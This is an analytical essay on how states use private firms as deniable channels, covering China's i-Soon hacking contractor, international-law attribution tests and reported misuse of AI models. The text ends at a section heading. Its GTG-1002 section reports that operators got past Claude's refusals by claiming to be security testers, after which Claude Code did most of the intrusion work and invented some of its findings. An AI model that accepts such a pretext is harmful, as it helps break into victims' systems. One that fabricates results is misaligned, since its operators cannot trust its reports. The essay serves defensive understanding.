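# How states use private firms as deniable channels to frontier AI

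## What a deniable private channel is

Governments have long used private companies for work they don't want to admit to. A company can hire people, buy equipment and sign contracts without a ministry's name on any of it. If the work is discovered, the government can say that the company acted for its own reasons. This now matters for AI because private companies build the frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) and decide who may use them. A state that a developer would turn away can use a firm to seek access on its behalf.

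A US criminal case shows the older form of this arrangement, in which a state used a private firm for hacking, as it might now use one for AI. In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese national, to face charges over computer intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021, some of which targeted American research on COVID-19, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Xu allegedly worked at the time for Shanghai Powerock Network, which the US Justice Department calls one of many "enabling" companies that hacked for the Chinese government. Prosecutors say that officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, an arm of China's Ministry of State Security, directed the work. The Justice Department says that in late February 2021 Xu told one of these officers about his successful break-ins, and the officer sent him to a colleague for a list of others. It also says that using such firms obscured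 the government's role. The department had not yet proved these allegations in court when it announced the extradition.

Deniability is a state's ability to reject responsibility for an act because others cannot show its link to the people who did it. A state can keep that ability even when it is strongly suspected. A nominally private firm is privately owned on paper but does work a state commissions, directs or benefits from. It may also do plenty of real business. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), a review of a book on hackers who work for states, describes Chosun Expo, which North and South Korea set up as a joint e-commerce and lottery venture. After the South pulled out, the North kept it running. The company sold software and freelance programming to ordinary customers, while a political attaché, separate from the manager, watched the staff. US prosecutors called it a front for the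 North Korean government and charged one of its employees, Park Jin Hyok, in a hacking conspiracy that included the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

Hiding is only one reason states use private hackers. Mannan also lists a shortage of skilled people in government, the lower cost and risk compared with open conflict, and the hope that hackers on the payroll will leave their own government alone. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, finds the talent explanation incomplete, because some states with excellent hackers of their own still delegate. In frontier AI, private firms do have the better tools, and a state may go through a firm simply to get access to its models. Using a private company is therefore weaker evidence that a state wants to hide in AI than it is in hacking.

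### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

*Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), by the political scientist Tim Maurer, defines a proxy as an intermediary that takes part in an offensive cyber operation which a beneficiary knowingly enables, actively or passively. Maurer's shorter article *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies* (2018) sorts relationships with proxies into delegation, orchestration and passive support. The book calls passive support "sanctioning", in the sense of knowingly tolerating.

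In delegation, the closest relationship, the state hands over a task and keeps effective control of whoever carries it out. Maurer's main example is the United States, where Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, requires contractors' staff to be citizens with top-secret clearance, forbids remote work and can punish breaches with civil penalties or arrest. In orchestration, the state gives money, equipment or intelligence to a group that already shares its aims, and controls it less closely. Iran did this with students who had been hacking independently before 2012. Sanctioning only requires the state to tolerate what a group does. In 2007 a pro-Russian youth movement knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government sites offline after Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue, and on Maurer's reading the Russian government chose not to stop it.

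A country can move along this scale. Weber's *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations* (2018) summarises Maurer's account of China as moving from sanctioning under Jiang Zemin to orchestration under Hu Jintao and delegation under Xi Jinping. The leak from the contractor i-Soon made it much clearer how the commercial side of the Chinese market works. Weber also doubts that the categories are as distinct as Maurer's book suggests. Maurer treats American delegation as a matter of contracts and monitoring, not ideology, but requiring contractors to be citizens with clearances already selects for shared loyalty. The US security firm FireEye also published reports on Chinese and Russian hackers that nobody had commissioned, which looks to Weber more like orchestration.

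The typology applies fairly well to AI. A ministry delegates when it contracts a firm to run a model for it, and orchestrates when it subsidises a start-up because their aims coincide. A government sanctions resellers' conduct when it knows they are breaking a foreign developer's terms on its territory and leaves them alone. The typology doesn't settle when the state is responsible for the result. Maurer draws the line between delegation and orchestration at the degree of control at which international law treats a proxy's acts as the state's own, and that threshold is disputed.

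### When a state answers for a firm's acts

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the rules on state responsibility in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Private conduct is generally not attributable to a state, but there are four exceptions that can apply to a company.

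Article 4 covers state organs at any level of government, such as ministries, armies, police and courts. A state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that acts as its organ by denying it that status. The International Court of Justice has added that a group with no official status can count as an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Few companies with other customers would meet that description.

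Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission gives the example of a private security firm that runs a prison. Only conduct in that public role is attributed to the state, so a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it polices but not when it sells tickets. Whether the company is publicly or privately owned does not decide whether Article 5 applies.

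Article 8 matters most for contractors. It attributes conduct to a state if the person or group was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, "in carrying out the conduct". Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific act at issue. The Commission adds that international law respects the separateness of companies, except where the corporate form is a mere device for fraud or evasion. A company's conduct is therefore not attributable to a state merely because the state founded or owns the company. A tribunal declined to attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its state-owned oil company because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

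Under Article 11, private conduct is attributed to a state if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. Iran did so in 1979 when its leaders endorsed the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran and decided to prolong it. Verbal approval alone is not enough.

Courts have given two answers to how much control Article 8 requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on United States support for the contras, rebels it had paid and supplied to fight the government of Nicaragua. The court held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but not for the contras' abuses as a whole. For those, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. The court applied the same test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre, in which Bosnian Serb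 forces killed more than 7,000 men. Belgrade had financed those forces and paid some of their officers, but this was not enough, because the court required proof of control or instructions for each operation in which violations occurred.

The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had meanwhile chosen a looser test. In its 1999 appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the judges had to decide whether Bosnian Serb units legally belonged to another state, which would make the war international. They asked whether that state had "overall control" of the units. According to the tribunal's own summary, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, this means that the state must do more than finance and equip a force, and must also help plan and supervise its military operations. The state need not choose targets or order each attack. The judges kept this test for organised, military-type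 groups, as shown by the extracts in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, from the tribunal's successor body, the IRMCT. For a lone individual, or a group without military organisation, they required specific instructions for the act or public approval after it. The Commission had reservations about the looser test and pointed out that the tribunal was trying individuals, not deciding state responsibility.

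### One contractor under both tests

Corvane is an invented company in a country at war with its neighbour. Its founder owns all the shares. Its staff work in teams with ranks, a commander and standing orders. The defence ministry pays most of its costs, supplies its servers, trains its teams and meets the commander every month to plan which sectors of the enemy's economy to disrupt. Corvane chooses the individual targets and keeps a few commercial clients. A team breaks into a hospital network across the border and wipes the patient records. The ministry truthfully says it had never heard of the hospital.

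Articles 4 and 5 do not cover Corvane, because it has some autonomy and no legal public powers. The effective control test concerns the break-in itself. The ministry neither ordered nor ran it, so under that test only Corvane is responsible. The overall control test concerns the ministry's relationship with Corvane as a whole. Because the ministry finances, equips and trains Corvane and helps plan its campaign, the state is responsible for the wiped records under this test.

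If Corvane were instead an office of programmers with a ministry as its main client, and there were no war, ranks or standing orders, the facts about money and planning would be the same. But Corvane would no longer be a military-type group, so even the Tadić judges would require specific instructions. Most firms that buy or resell access to AI resemble this second version of Corvane, so the looser test would probably do very little to help a state they injured.

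One email from an officer naming the hospital would change the answer under every version. American prosecutors allege roughly this about Xu, claiming that his handlers directed the intrusions. If they are right, the company in the middle affected only what outsiders could see, not the legal position. Maurer wants states to control proxies tightly, because loosely controlled ones escalate and spread dangerous skills. But Weber notes that tighter control makes denial harder, which gives states a reason to keep control loose.

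If attribution fails, the state may still be responsible for its own conduct. It can be responsible for the support it gave, as the United States was in 1986. It can also be responsible for knowingly letting its territory be used for acts against other states' rights, which the International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that states have a duty not to do. Maurer sees this duty of "due diligence" as a partial way around the problem. Mannan calls it murky, and states do not agree on what it requires online.

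### Three kinds of attribution

People use "attribution" to mean either finding out who is responsible for an act or deciding it in law. Legal attribution is the exercise just described, with evidence that a judge can examine. One claims tribunal required identifying "with reasonable certainty" both the actors and their association with the state. A criminal indictment is also a legal document, but convicting a person such as Xu would establish that person's guilt and leave China's responsibility under international law undecided.

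Intelligence attribution is a judgment by analysts, usually from secret sources, with a stated level of confidence. In American usage, high confidence means good information from several sources, medium (the agencies write "moderate") means credible information without enough corroboration, and low means fragmentary or doubtful information. These levels describe the evidence rather than the probability of the event, and a high-confidence judgment can be wrong. Agencies can have different levels of confidence based on the same material. In the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump's chances, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

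Companies base their attributions on what they can observe themselves. A security firm groups intrusions that share tools and infrastructure and names the group, but it may not know who employs the hackers. *China's Covert Capabilities*, by the US security company SentinelOne, notes that until the July 2025 indictment nobody had publicly tied the two firms in Xu's case to Hafnium, a hacking group that researchers had followed for years. An AI developer's logs can contain prompts, the model's answers, payment details, network addresses and hours of activity. They are good evidence of what an account did but much weaker evidence of who gave the orders. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, labels the groups it has seen misusing them with GTG numbers, such as GTG-1002. These numbers primarily identify patterns of use rather than firms or ministries. Developers use the same confidence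 levels as intelligence agencies, but outsiders can seldom check the logs on which those judgments are based.

### Six ways to reach a frontier model

What a developer can log depends on how the user got to the model.

| Route | Who can see the user | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account with the developer | The developer sees the account, the payment and the prompts | Whoever stands behind the account holder |
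| Cloud platform that hosts the developer's model | The cloud company knows the paying customer; the developer may see little, depending on the contract | Often the prompts, from the developer |
| Relay service, which passes requests on under its own accounts | The relay's operator | The real user, from the developer |
| Open-weight model, which anyone can download and run | At most, the site that hosts the download | All later use |
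| Rented chips | The data-centre operator knows the customer and the amount of computing | Usually, what the customer runs |
| Own training | Nobody outside; suppliers know who bought the chips | The model and its users |

Open-weight models provide frontier AI only if a developer has released one that good. Rented chips don't come with a model, so the customer must bring an open-weight model or train a new one. A developer training its own model can also use distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, but the queries will show up in the logs of whoever serves that model.

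Even when a company opens an account directly, the developer may learn only the company's name. The end user, whoever finally uses the product, can be a ministry two contracts away, and the developer may never receive a document naming the beneficial owner, who ultimately owns or controls the company. The routes also leave different evidence. Misuse of accounts comes to light largely because developers look for it and publish what they find. When a military unit runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer has no log of its use, and outsiders have to rely on procurement notices, research papers, leaks and spies. A count of cases reported mostly by developers would therefore overrepresent accounts and relay services, however common the other routes were.

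## i-Soon and the Chinese market for hired hackers

China has a large market for hired hackers, who break into computers for paying clients. Its best-documented firm is i-Soon, known in Mandarin as Anxun, which Wu Haibo founded in Shanghai in 2010. Wu had been an early member of Green Army, China's first hacktivist group, and one of the "red hackers" who offered their skills to the Communist Party, according to Kang and Soo's *Inside Chinese hacking company’s culture of influence, alcohol and sex* (2024). By early 2024 i-Soon had about 70 employees and three subsidiaries. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering* (2024), by the French security company HarfangLab, found that the hackers worked mainly in Chengdu.

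i-Soon did not hide its customers. Its website named the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, along with 11 provincial-level security bureaus and some 40 municipal police departments, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. The company also held the highest secrecy classification open to a firm outside state ownership, the analyst Mei Danowski told Krebs on Security (2024), and could therefore do classified research on state security. China could hardly deny that its police bought from i-Soon. It could still deny that any official had asked the company to break into a particular foreign mailbox.

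### The leaked files

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted i-Soon's internal documents on GitHub. The leak contained more than 570 files, images and chat logs, according to *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (The Day, 2024). Employees did not dispute that the files were real, and told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how they got out. HarfangLab saw no sign of tampering but could not rule out that someone had removed or altered documents, and it warned that sales brochures may exaggerate. Its analysts used language models to quickly transcribe, translate and summarise the Chinese material, so a foreign language now protects a contractor's files less than it once did.

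Nobody has established who posted the i-Soon files. Many observers suspected a disgruntled employee, because the chats are full of complaints about pay and working conditions. HarfangLab's analyst thought a foreign hacking group more likely, but said this was an opinion without a factual basis. The damaging evidence came from i-Soon's staff, who discussed victims by name on messaging apps and carried out break-ins with the same tools that i-Soon sold to customers.

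Researchers could then connect the company to hacking groups they had followed under other names. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* (2024) linked it to RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP. One network address in the chats also appeared in an earlier report on phone attacks against Tibetans. Specialists already had reason to suspect i-Soon, because Danowski had written in October 2023 about its links to another group, APT41. The leak added information about its customers and products, and showed what its staff said about the work.

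According to Kang and Soo, the chats also describe how executives won business by courting officials with banquets and late-night drinking, colluding with competitors to rig bids, and paying thousands of dollars in "introduction fees" to contacts who brought them projects. i-Soon did not comment on the documents. One target list marks Britain's foreign ministry as already taken by another contractor. i-Soon had an agreement not to poach staff from Chengdu 404, a neighbouring firm that the FBI had linked to APT41, and the two later went to court against each other.

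i-Soon was not especially skilled. It advertised an "arsenal" of software flaws unknown to their makers, but HarfangLab found almost none in its catalogue and concluded that it could not develop its own. It relied mainly on phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their passwords. Its lists still include ministries, telephone companies and armed forces across Asia, Africa and Europe, although HarfangLab could not always tell whether i-Soon had broken in or only considered it.

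### Break-ins to order and on speculation

In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 people. Eight had worked for i-Soon, including Wu and the chief operating officer, Chen Cheng. Two were police officers, Wang Liyu in Chengdu and Sheng Jing in Shenzhen. The other two, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, allegedly belonged to the hacking group APT27. The department's *Sealed Indictment* covers the ten people in the i-Soon case and is the fullest account of the business. No court has tested its allegations.

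Prosecutors say i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. The bureaus sometimes acted independently, so the company could sell to several of them. It charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analysing the contents. It also sold hacking software and taught police officers to hack. In 2021 it took in tens of millions of dollars, and its executives expected about $75 million a year by 2025.

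Some of the alleged break-ins began with an order:

- In December 2016 Wang told i-Soon to attack the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party, and the company knocked it offline for a time.
- In February 2017 police had i-Soon break into the email of an executive at a Hong Kong newspaper. Wang received the contents, and i-Soon later gave data from the same account to the Ministry of State Security.
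- In September 2017 Sheng asked which internet addresses inside China had visited the New York newspaper's site, in order to find dissidents. i-Soon sold the police a spreadsheet.
- Between 2017 and 2019 both officers directed repeated attacks on the accounts of a dissident living in the United States and the dissident's associates.

Officers sometimes took part themselves. In May 2017 Wang allegedly gave i-Soon the administrator's password for the New York newspaper's site. In 2018 police used i-Soon's Gmail software to get into the account of an employee at another American newspaper.

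In other cases i-Soon broke in first and looked for a buyer afterwards. In 2022 its employees stole email from the New York State Assembly and offered it to several branches of the Ministry of State Security. They used as a sample a message to a legislator's office from members of a religious group that China bans. Chen also sold the ministry access to mailboxes at Taiwan's foreign ministry, which a close associate of the company had obtained. The Chinese ministry particularly wanted the mailboxes because they held correspondence with the US State Department.

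Speculative hacking could fail. In late 2022 Chen, who had left i-Soon by then, offered the Ministry of State Security access to mailboxes at South Korea's foreign ministry and had samples to show, but the associate who had supplied them never regained access. Prosecutors name no customer for several other targets, including the US Defense Intelligence Agency, where i-Soon sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts without success.

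HarfangLab found the same practice in the leaked files. i-Soon would take a few documents from a network, show them to officials and try to sell the rest. Some chats suggest that it secretly kept access to networks before it had a customer for them.

### What China would answer for

If the allegations are true, China's legal responsibility differs from one break-in to the next. Wang and Sheng are police officers, so anything they did in that role, including handing over a password, counts as the state's own conduct. The attacks they ordered would also meet the strict test of effective control, because they gave instructions for those specific operations.

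By contrast, prosecutors say nobody in government had asked i-Soon to break into the New York State Assembly's email. Offering the stolen emails to an intelligence service afterwards does not make the theft an act of the state, and nor would the service buying them, unless China acknowledged the theft as its own. The looser "overall control" test would not make China responsible either, because it applies to organised armed groups and i-Soon is a company. A victim state could still argue that China breached a duty of due diligence, though that duty is disputed.

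In one case between these two, i-Soon broke into the email of a large American religious organisation and offered access to both ministries. At least one of them showed interest and gave further direction. China would be responsible for what i-Soon did under that direction, but not for the original intrusion. A state that wants stolen email without legal responsibility therefore does best to buy from hackers who guess correctly what it wants. This is probably not why the speculative trade arose, since competing firms with many possible buyers have a commercial reason to build up stock.

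The US government emphasises concealment, and the FBI (2025) called the contractors and freelancers "a layer of plausible deniability" for China. i-Soon's catalogue also supports Mannan's point about scarce talent. Its software was easy to use and came with training, which HarfangLab took as a sign that police and military customers were expanding their hacking faster than they could find skilled people. Both explanations can be true, but the files contain clearer evidence of the skills shortage.

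The APT27 case involves freelancers more than a company. Prosecutors say that Yin stole data and that Zhou found buyers for it, only some of whom had ties to the Chinese government or military. Zhou allegedly sold some of the data through i-Soon. Axios's *U.S. indicts Chinese hackers in sweeping cyber espionage case* (2025) lists victims including technology and defence contractors, a large law firm, a university health system and a municipal government. Data could therefore pass from a thief through a broker and a company to a ministry without anyone in the ministry dealing with the thief.

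### What the charges and sanctions achieved

All ten people indicted in the i-Soon case were at large when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*. The department also seized the main web domain i-Soon used for advertising, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Such charges mostly restrict travel. They can lead to extradition, as they did when Italy extradited Xu Zewei, but only if the accused leave China.

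The leak hurt i-Soon before the indictment, which came a year later. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Chinese corporate records, the company was still in business in March 2025 but had shrunk and moved offices. Danowski wrote that i-Soon had been struggling to survive and that Chinese agencies regarded such a company as "disposable". The timing suggests that publicity and lost trust did more harm than the indictment. Exposure does not always do this much damage. HarfangLab noted in 2024 that Chengdu 404 was still operating years after US prosecutors had charged its staff.

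Britain sanctioned i-Soon in December 2025, saying it had targeted more than 80 government and private computer systems (UK government, *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity*, 2025). The European Union sanctioned the company in March 2026, along with Wu and Chen, whom the Council of the European Union (2026) held responsible for attacks on member states. Since i-Soon's known paying customers are Chinese agencies, freezing its assets in Europe probably costs it little.

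A second company on both lists, Integrity Technology Group of Beijing, offers a better test. It supplied the tools behind a hacking campaign that researchers call Flax Typhoon. Between 2022 and 2023 the hackers used its products to get into at least 65,600 devices in six EU countries, according to an EU statement quoted by SecurityWeek. In October 2026 the United States and other countries took down more of its tools and seized the websites that supported them, as Greig reported in *International coalition seizes tools used by cyber firm behind Flax Typhoon* (2026). Sanctions had not disabled the company's tools, and although the seizures disrupted some of them, the company can try to replace those.

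China has rejected every accusation. After the leak, a government spokesperson said the government had "no links" to the reported activities and that it opposes and prosecutes all cyberattacks. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the American measures in 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025). China's government called the British sanctions "political manipulation" (Arab News, *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms*, 2025). It called the EU sanctions "unlawful" and urged the EU to "rectify its erroneous practices" (Free Malaysia Today, *China calls latest EU cyber sanctions ‘unlawful’*, 2026).

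### Other contractors since 2025

i-Soon was one supplier among many, and its decline did not remove the demand. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it "almost certain" that China's private security firms, data brokers and hired hackers support state-linked operations. In August 2025 Britain and 12 other countries linked three more Chinese companies to Salt Typhoon, a campaign that targeted telecommunications, transport and military networks, the UK government said.

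More internal files have come out. *The Knownsec Leak*, by DomainTools, describes files from Knownsec, another government supplier, whose products purport to take over email accounts and map internal networks. In May 2025 a new account on a criminal forum offered documents from VenusTech, a large listed security company that had given Integrity Technology start-up money, according to SpyCloud, an American security firm. In August 2026 somebody advertised what they said were Integrity Technology's own files and soon afterwards said they had sold them, though the seller's word is the only evidence of the sale. KELA, a threat-intelligence company, noticed that the seller typed a Chinese full stop, which suggests a Chinese-language keyboard but is weak evidence of who the seller was.

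When a hacking group works for several kinds of client, its past work for a government is weak evidence of who paid for its latest break-in. Two cases from August 2026 illustrate the problem. US authorities disrupted platforms belonging to QTFY, a group they describe as state-sponsored, which sold hacking services to the Chinese government and to others (Kovacs, 2026, *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*). Broadcom researchers linked Jewelbug, a suspected Chinese state group, to hack-for-hire work and possibly to cryptocurrency fraud (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Link Suspected Chinese APT to Hack-for-Hire Operations*).

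### A market with mostly private clients

India has a hack-for-hire industry whose known clients are mostly private. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *Dark Basin*, a report on a hacking operation against thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents. The targets included American groups campaigning over ExxonMobil's record on climate change. Citizen Lab linked the operation with high confidence to BellTroX, a small company in Delhi, but could not show who commissioned it. BellTroX's owner denied wrongdoing.

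In 2022 Reuters published an investigation based on a database of more than 80,000 emails that Indian hackers had sent to some 13,000 targets over seven years. It identified 35 lawsuits in which the hackers had tried to get documents from one side. Private detectives often hired the hackers, so a litigant could deny having done so, much as a ministry can. Reuters reported in 2023 that Appin, an older Delhi company, had hacked for Indian security agencies as well as for private investigators. Lawyers for its co-founder, Rajat Khare, denied that he was involved in hacking for hire, and an Indian court forced Reuters to take the article down for about ten months.

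The Chinese and Indian markets differ mainly in their buyers. A Chinese contractor that steals a foreign ministry's email has few obvious customers besides its own government, so the choice of victim is some evidence of who wanted the data. An Indian firm that steals a company's email could be working for a rival, a creditor or the other side in a lawsuit. The hacking firm's name doesn't identify the client in either country.

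### AI in i-Soon's products

i-Soon was already selling AI before hackers could use frontier models for much of their work. Its email analysis platform took in stolen messages, let police search them and drew up a network of who wrote to whom. i-Soon advertised "deep learning", which means training neural networks with many layers, as the part that classified messages and pulled out information. From the screenshots and manuals, HarfangLab guessed that this meant recognising phone numbers, matching names to addresses and working out who was whose manager. It dated the use of AI for such work to 2022 at the latest. Nobody outside the company has published a test of how well it worked.

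HarfangLab concluded that i-Soon's main problem was handling the data it stole, because a company builds an email analysis platform only when it has more email than its analysts can read. HarfangLab had little doubt that later versions would use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. In the leaked catalogue, people planned and carried out the phishing, and AI sorted the stolen data afterwards.

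i-Soon sold the platform both as an online service and as software for the customer's own premises. Outsiders learned of it because i-Soon's files leaked, whereas Anthropic found the hacking group GTG-1002 by watching its own accounts.

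## A state espionage group that posed as a security firm

Anthropic noticed the group it calls GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating the extent of its activity, banning accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and tried to break into about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands and operate other software as well as write code.

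### What Claude did and what people did

The operators chose the targets, and software they had built set Claude to work on several at once. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of surveying a network, breaking in and sorting the stolen data. The operators decided whether to go from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic estimated in a shorter announcement that they made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

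Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. It could not see what the operators did outside Claude, so the human share may be higher. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak activity given in its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results before acting on them.

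### A security firm that nobody has named

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators needed an innocent reason for their requests. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. In the announcement's version, they told Claude that it was itself an employee of such a firm. The story was plausible because real security companies do break into their clients' systems with permission. Many of the technical steps are the same as in a real attack, and the request alone is not enough to tell whether the network's owner has agreed. The story worked long enough for the operators to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems.

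Neither version names a firm, and Anthropic does not say who opened or paid for the accounts. As far as anyone has shown, the security firm existed only in the operators' prompts. Chosun Expo and i-Soon, by contrast, were real companies with staff and customers, and they put distance between a government and its victims. GTG-1002's story only had to get a model to comply. The case shows that private business is a useful disguise, but not that a contractor did the hacking.

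A contractor may still have been involved, since "state-sponsored" can describe an intelligence officer, a company or a freelancer. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* argues that GTG-1002's broad targeting fits the way China's hacking businesses work. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted. That could have been a contractor delivering to a customer or one department of a ministry handing over to another.

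### The evidence for a Chinese state sponsor

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Its report did not explain how it had identified the hackers, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story, pointed out. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

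- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers.
- Its targets matched what Klein would expect the Ministry of State Security to want.
- It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

Klein said Anthropic had other evidence it could not disclose. The overlap with known groups is probably the strongest of the three reasons, but outsiders cannot check it. The working hours suggest salaried staff in China, but private companies there have salaried staff too. The targets don't distinguish a ministry from a contractor either, because i-Soon's staff also picked victims by guessing what the ministry would buy.

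China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence", The Star reported. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking groups and methods, was more cautious than Anthropic. It calls GTG-1002 a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which does not necessarily mean the group is state-sponsored.

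### The dispute over the report

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Murray (2025) argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without these indicators, defenders could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that Anthropic's report contained nothing readers could act on, and that existing tools already detected the techniques it described.

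Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helped those organisations, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account. Anthropic has since changed its practice, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases. Indicators seldom reveal who an attacker works for, so publishing them would not have settled who sponsored GTG-1002.

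Critics also said that Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought existing automation could have been as efficient, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in. The House Committee on Homeland Security, which called Anthropic to testify, used the phrase "partially autonomous" in the title of its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony Following Report* (2025).

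Klein conceded much of this. He told CyberScoop that people built the software around Claude, which was the hardest part, and reviewed Claude's findings before it went further. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds because the 80 to 90% figure covers running the intrusions but not the skilled work of preparing the system.

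Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, when they could have built something in-house. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but the group invented a cover story, and China denied involvement. A simpler explanation is that the operators thought Claude Code was the best tool available and accepted the risk of losing some accounts. Other hackers who write in Chinese have since made the same choice, with no sign that they wanted publicity.

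### Claude Code and DeepSeek together

In July 2026 the security company Hunt.io published a case that did not depend on Anthropic's logs. While tracing servers linked to known malware, its researchers had found one in Hong Kong in June whose files anyone could read. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the server held more than 2,400 files, including stolen source code, fake login pages and attack notes in Simplified Chinese. The operators had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two companies in Taiwan. They had also copied web pages of the District of Columbia's council and a Pennsylvania county, apparently to prepare phishing, but Hunt.io found no break-in there.

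The files show Claude Code carrying out the tasks while a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek did the reasoning. Hunt.io calls this a two-model arrangement, but Claude Code is a program that passes requests to a model, so it could have been running on DeepSeek's model alone. In that case, Anthropic may have seen none of the prompts.

Hunt.io considers the evidence "consistent with China-based threat actor activity" but does not name a group or say that the Chinese state was involved. The operators also attacked payment and billing companies, which could interest either a spy agency or criminals. Hunt.io has no stake in Anthropic's claims about GTG-1002, and it found hackers using an AI agent at every stage from reconnaissance to phishing. That weakens the doubts raised in November 2025 about whether AI could do such work, but it does not settle who directed GTG-1002.

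### GTG-20006 and Russian intelligence

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main espionage case is GTG-20006. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which is weaker wording than the "high confidence" it used for GTG-1002. Martin (2026) explains in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

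Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations across the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, but not all of them were necessarily breached. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and arms companies. The hackers were especially interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

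As evidence for its attribution, Anthropic cites one operator's use of Russian, the group's methods and its choice of targets. A separate Microsoft investigation offers some support. It linked attacks on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi, which Anthropic says GTG-20006 carried out, to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic's account mentions no company between the hackers and the Russian state. If the attribution is right, an intelligence service got what it needed from a commercial AI product without using a contractor.

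The group also used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever security products began to recognise it. Anthropic emphasises the effect on defenders, whose new detection rules may work only briefly. The rewriting could also make attribution harder, because security firms link intrusions partly by finding the same tools in them.

### The Hunan group

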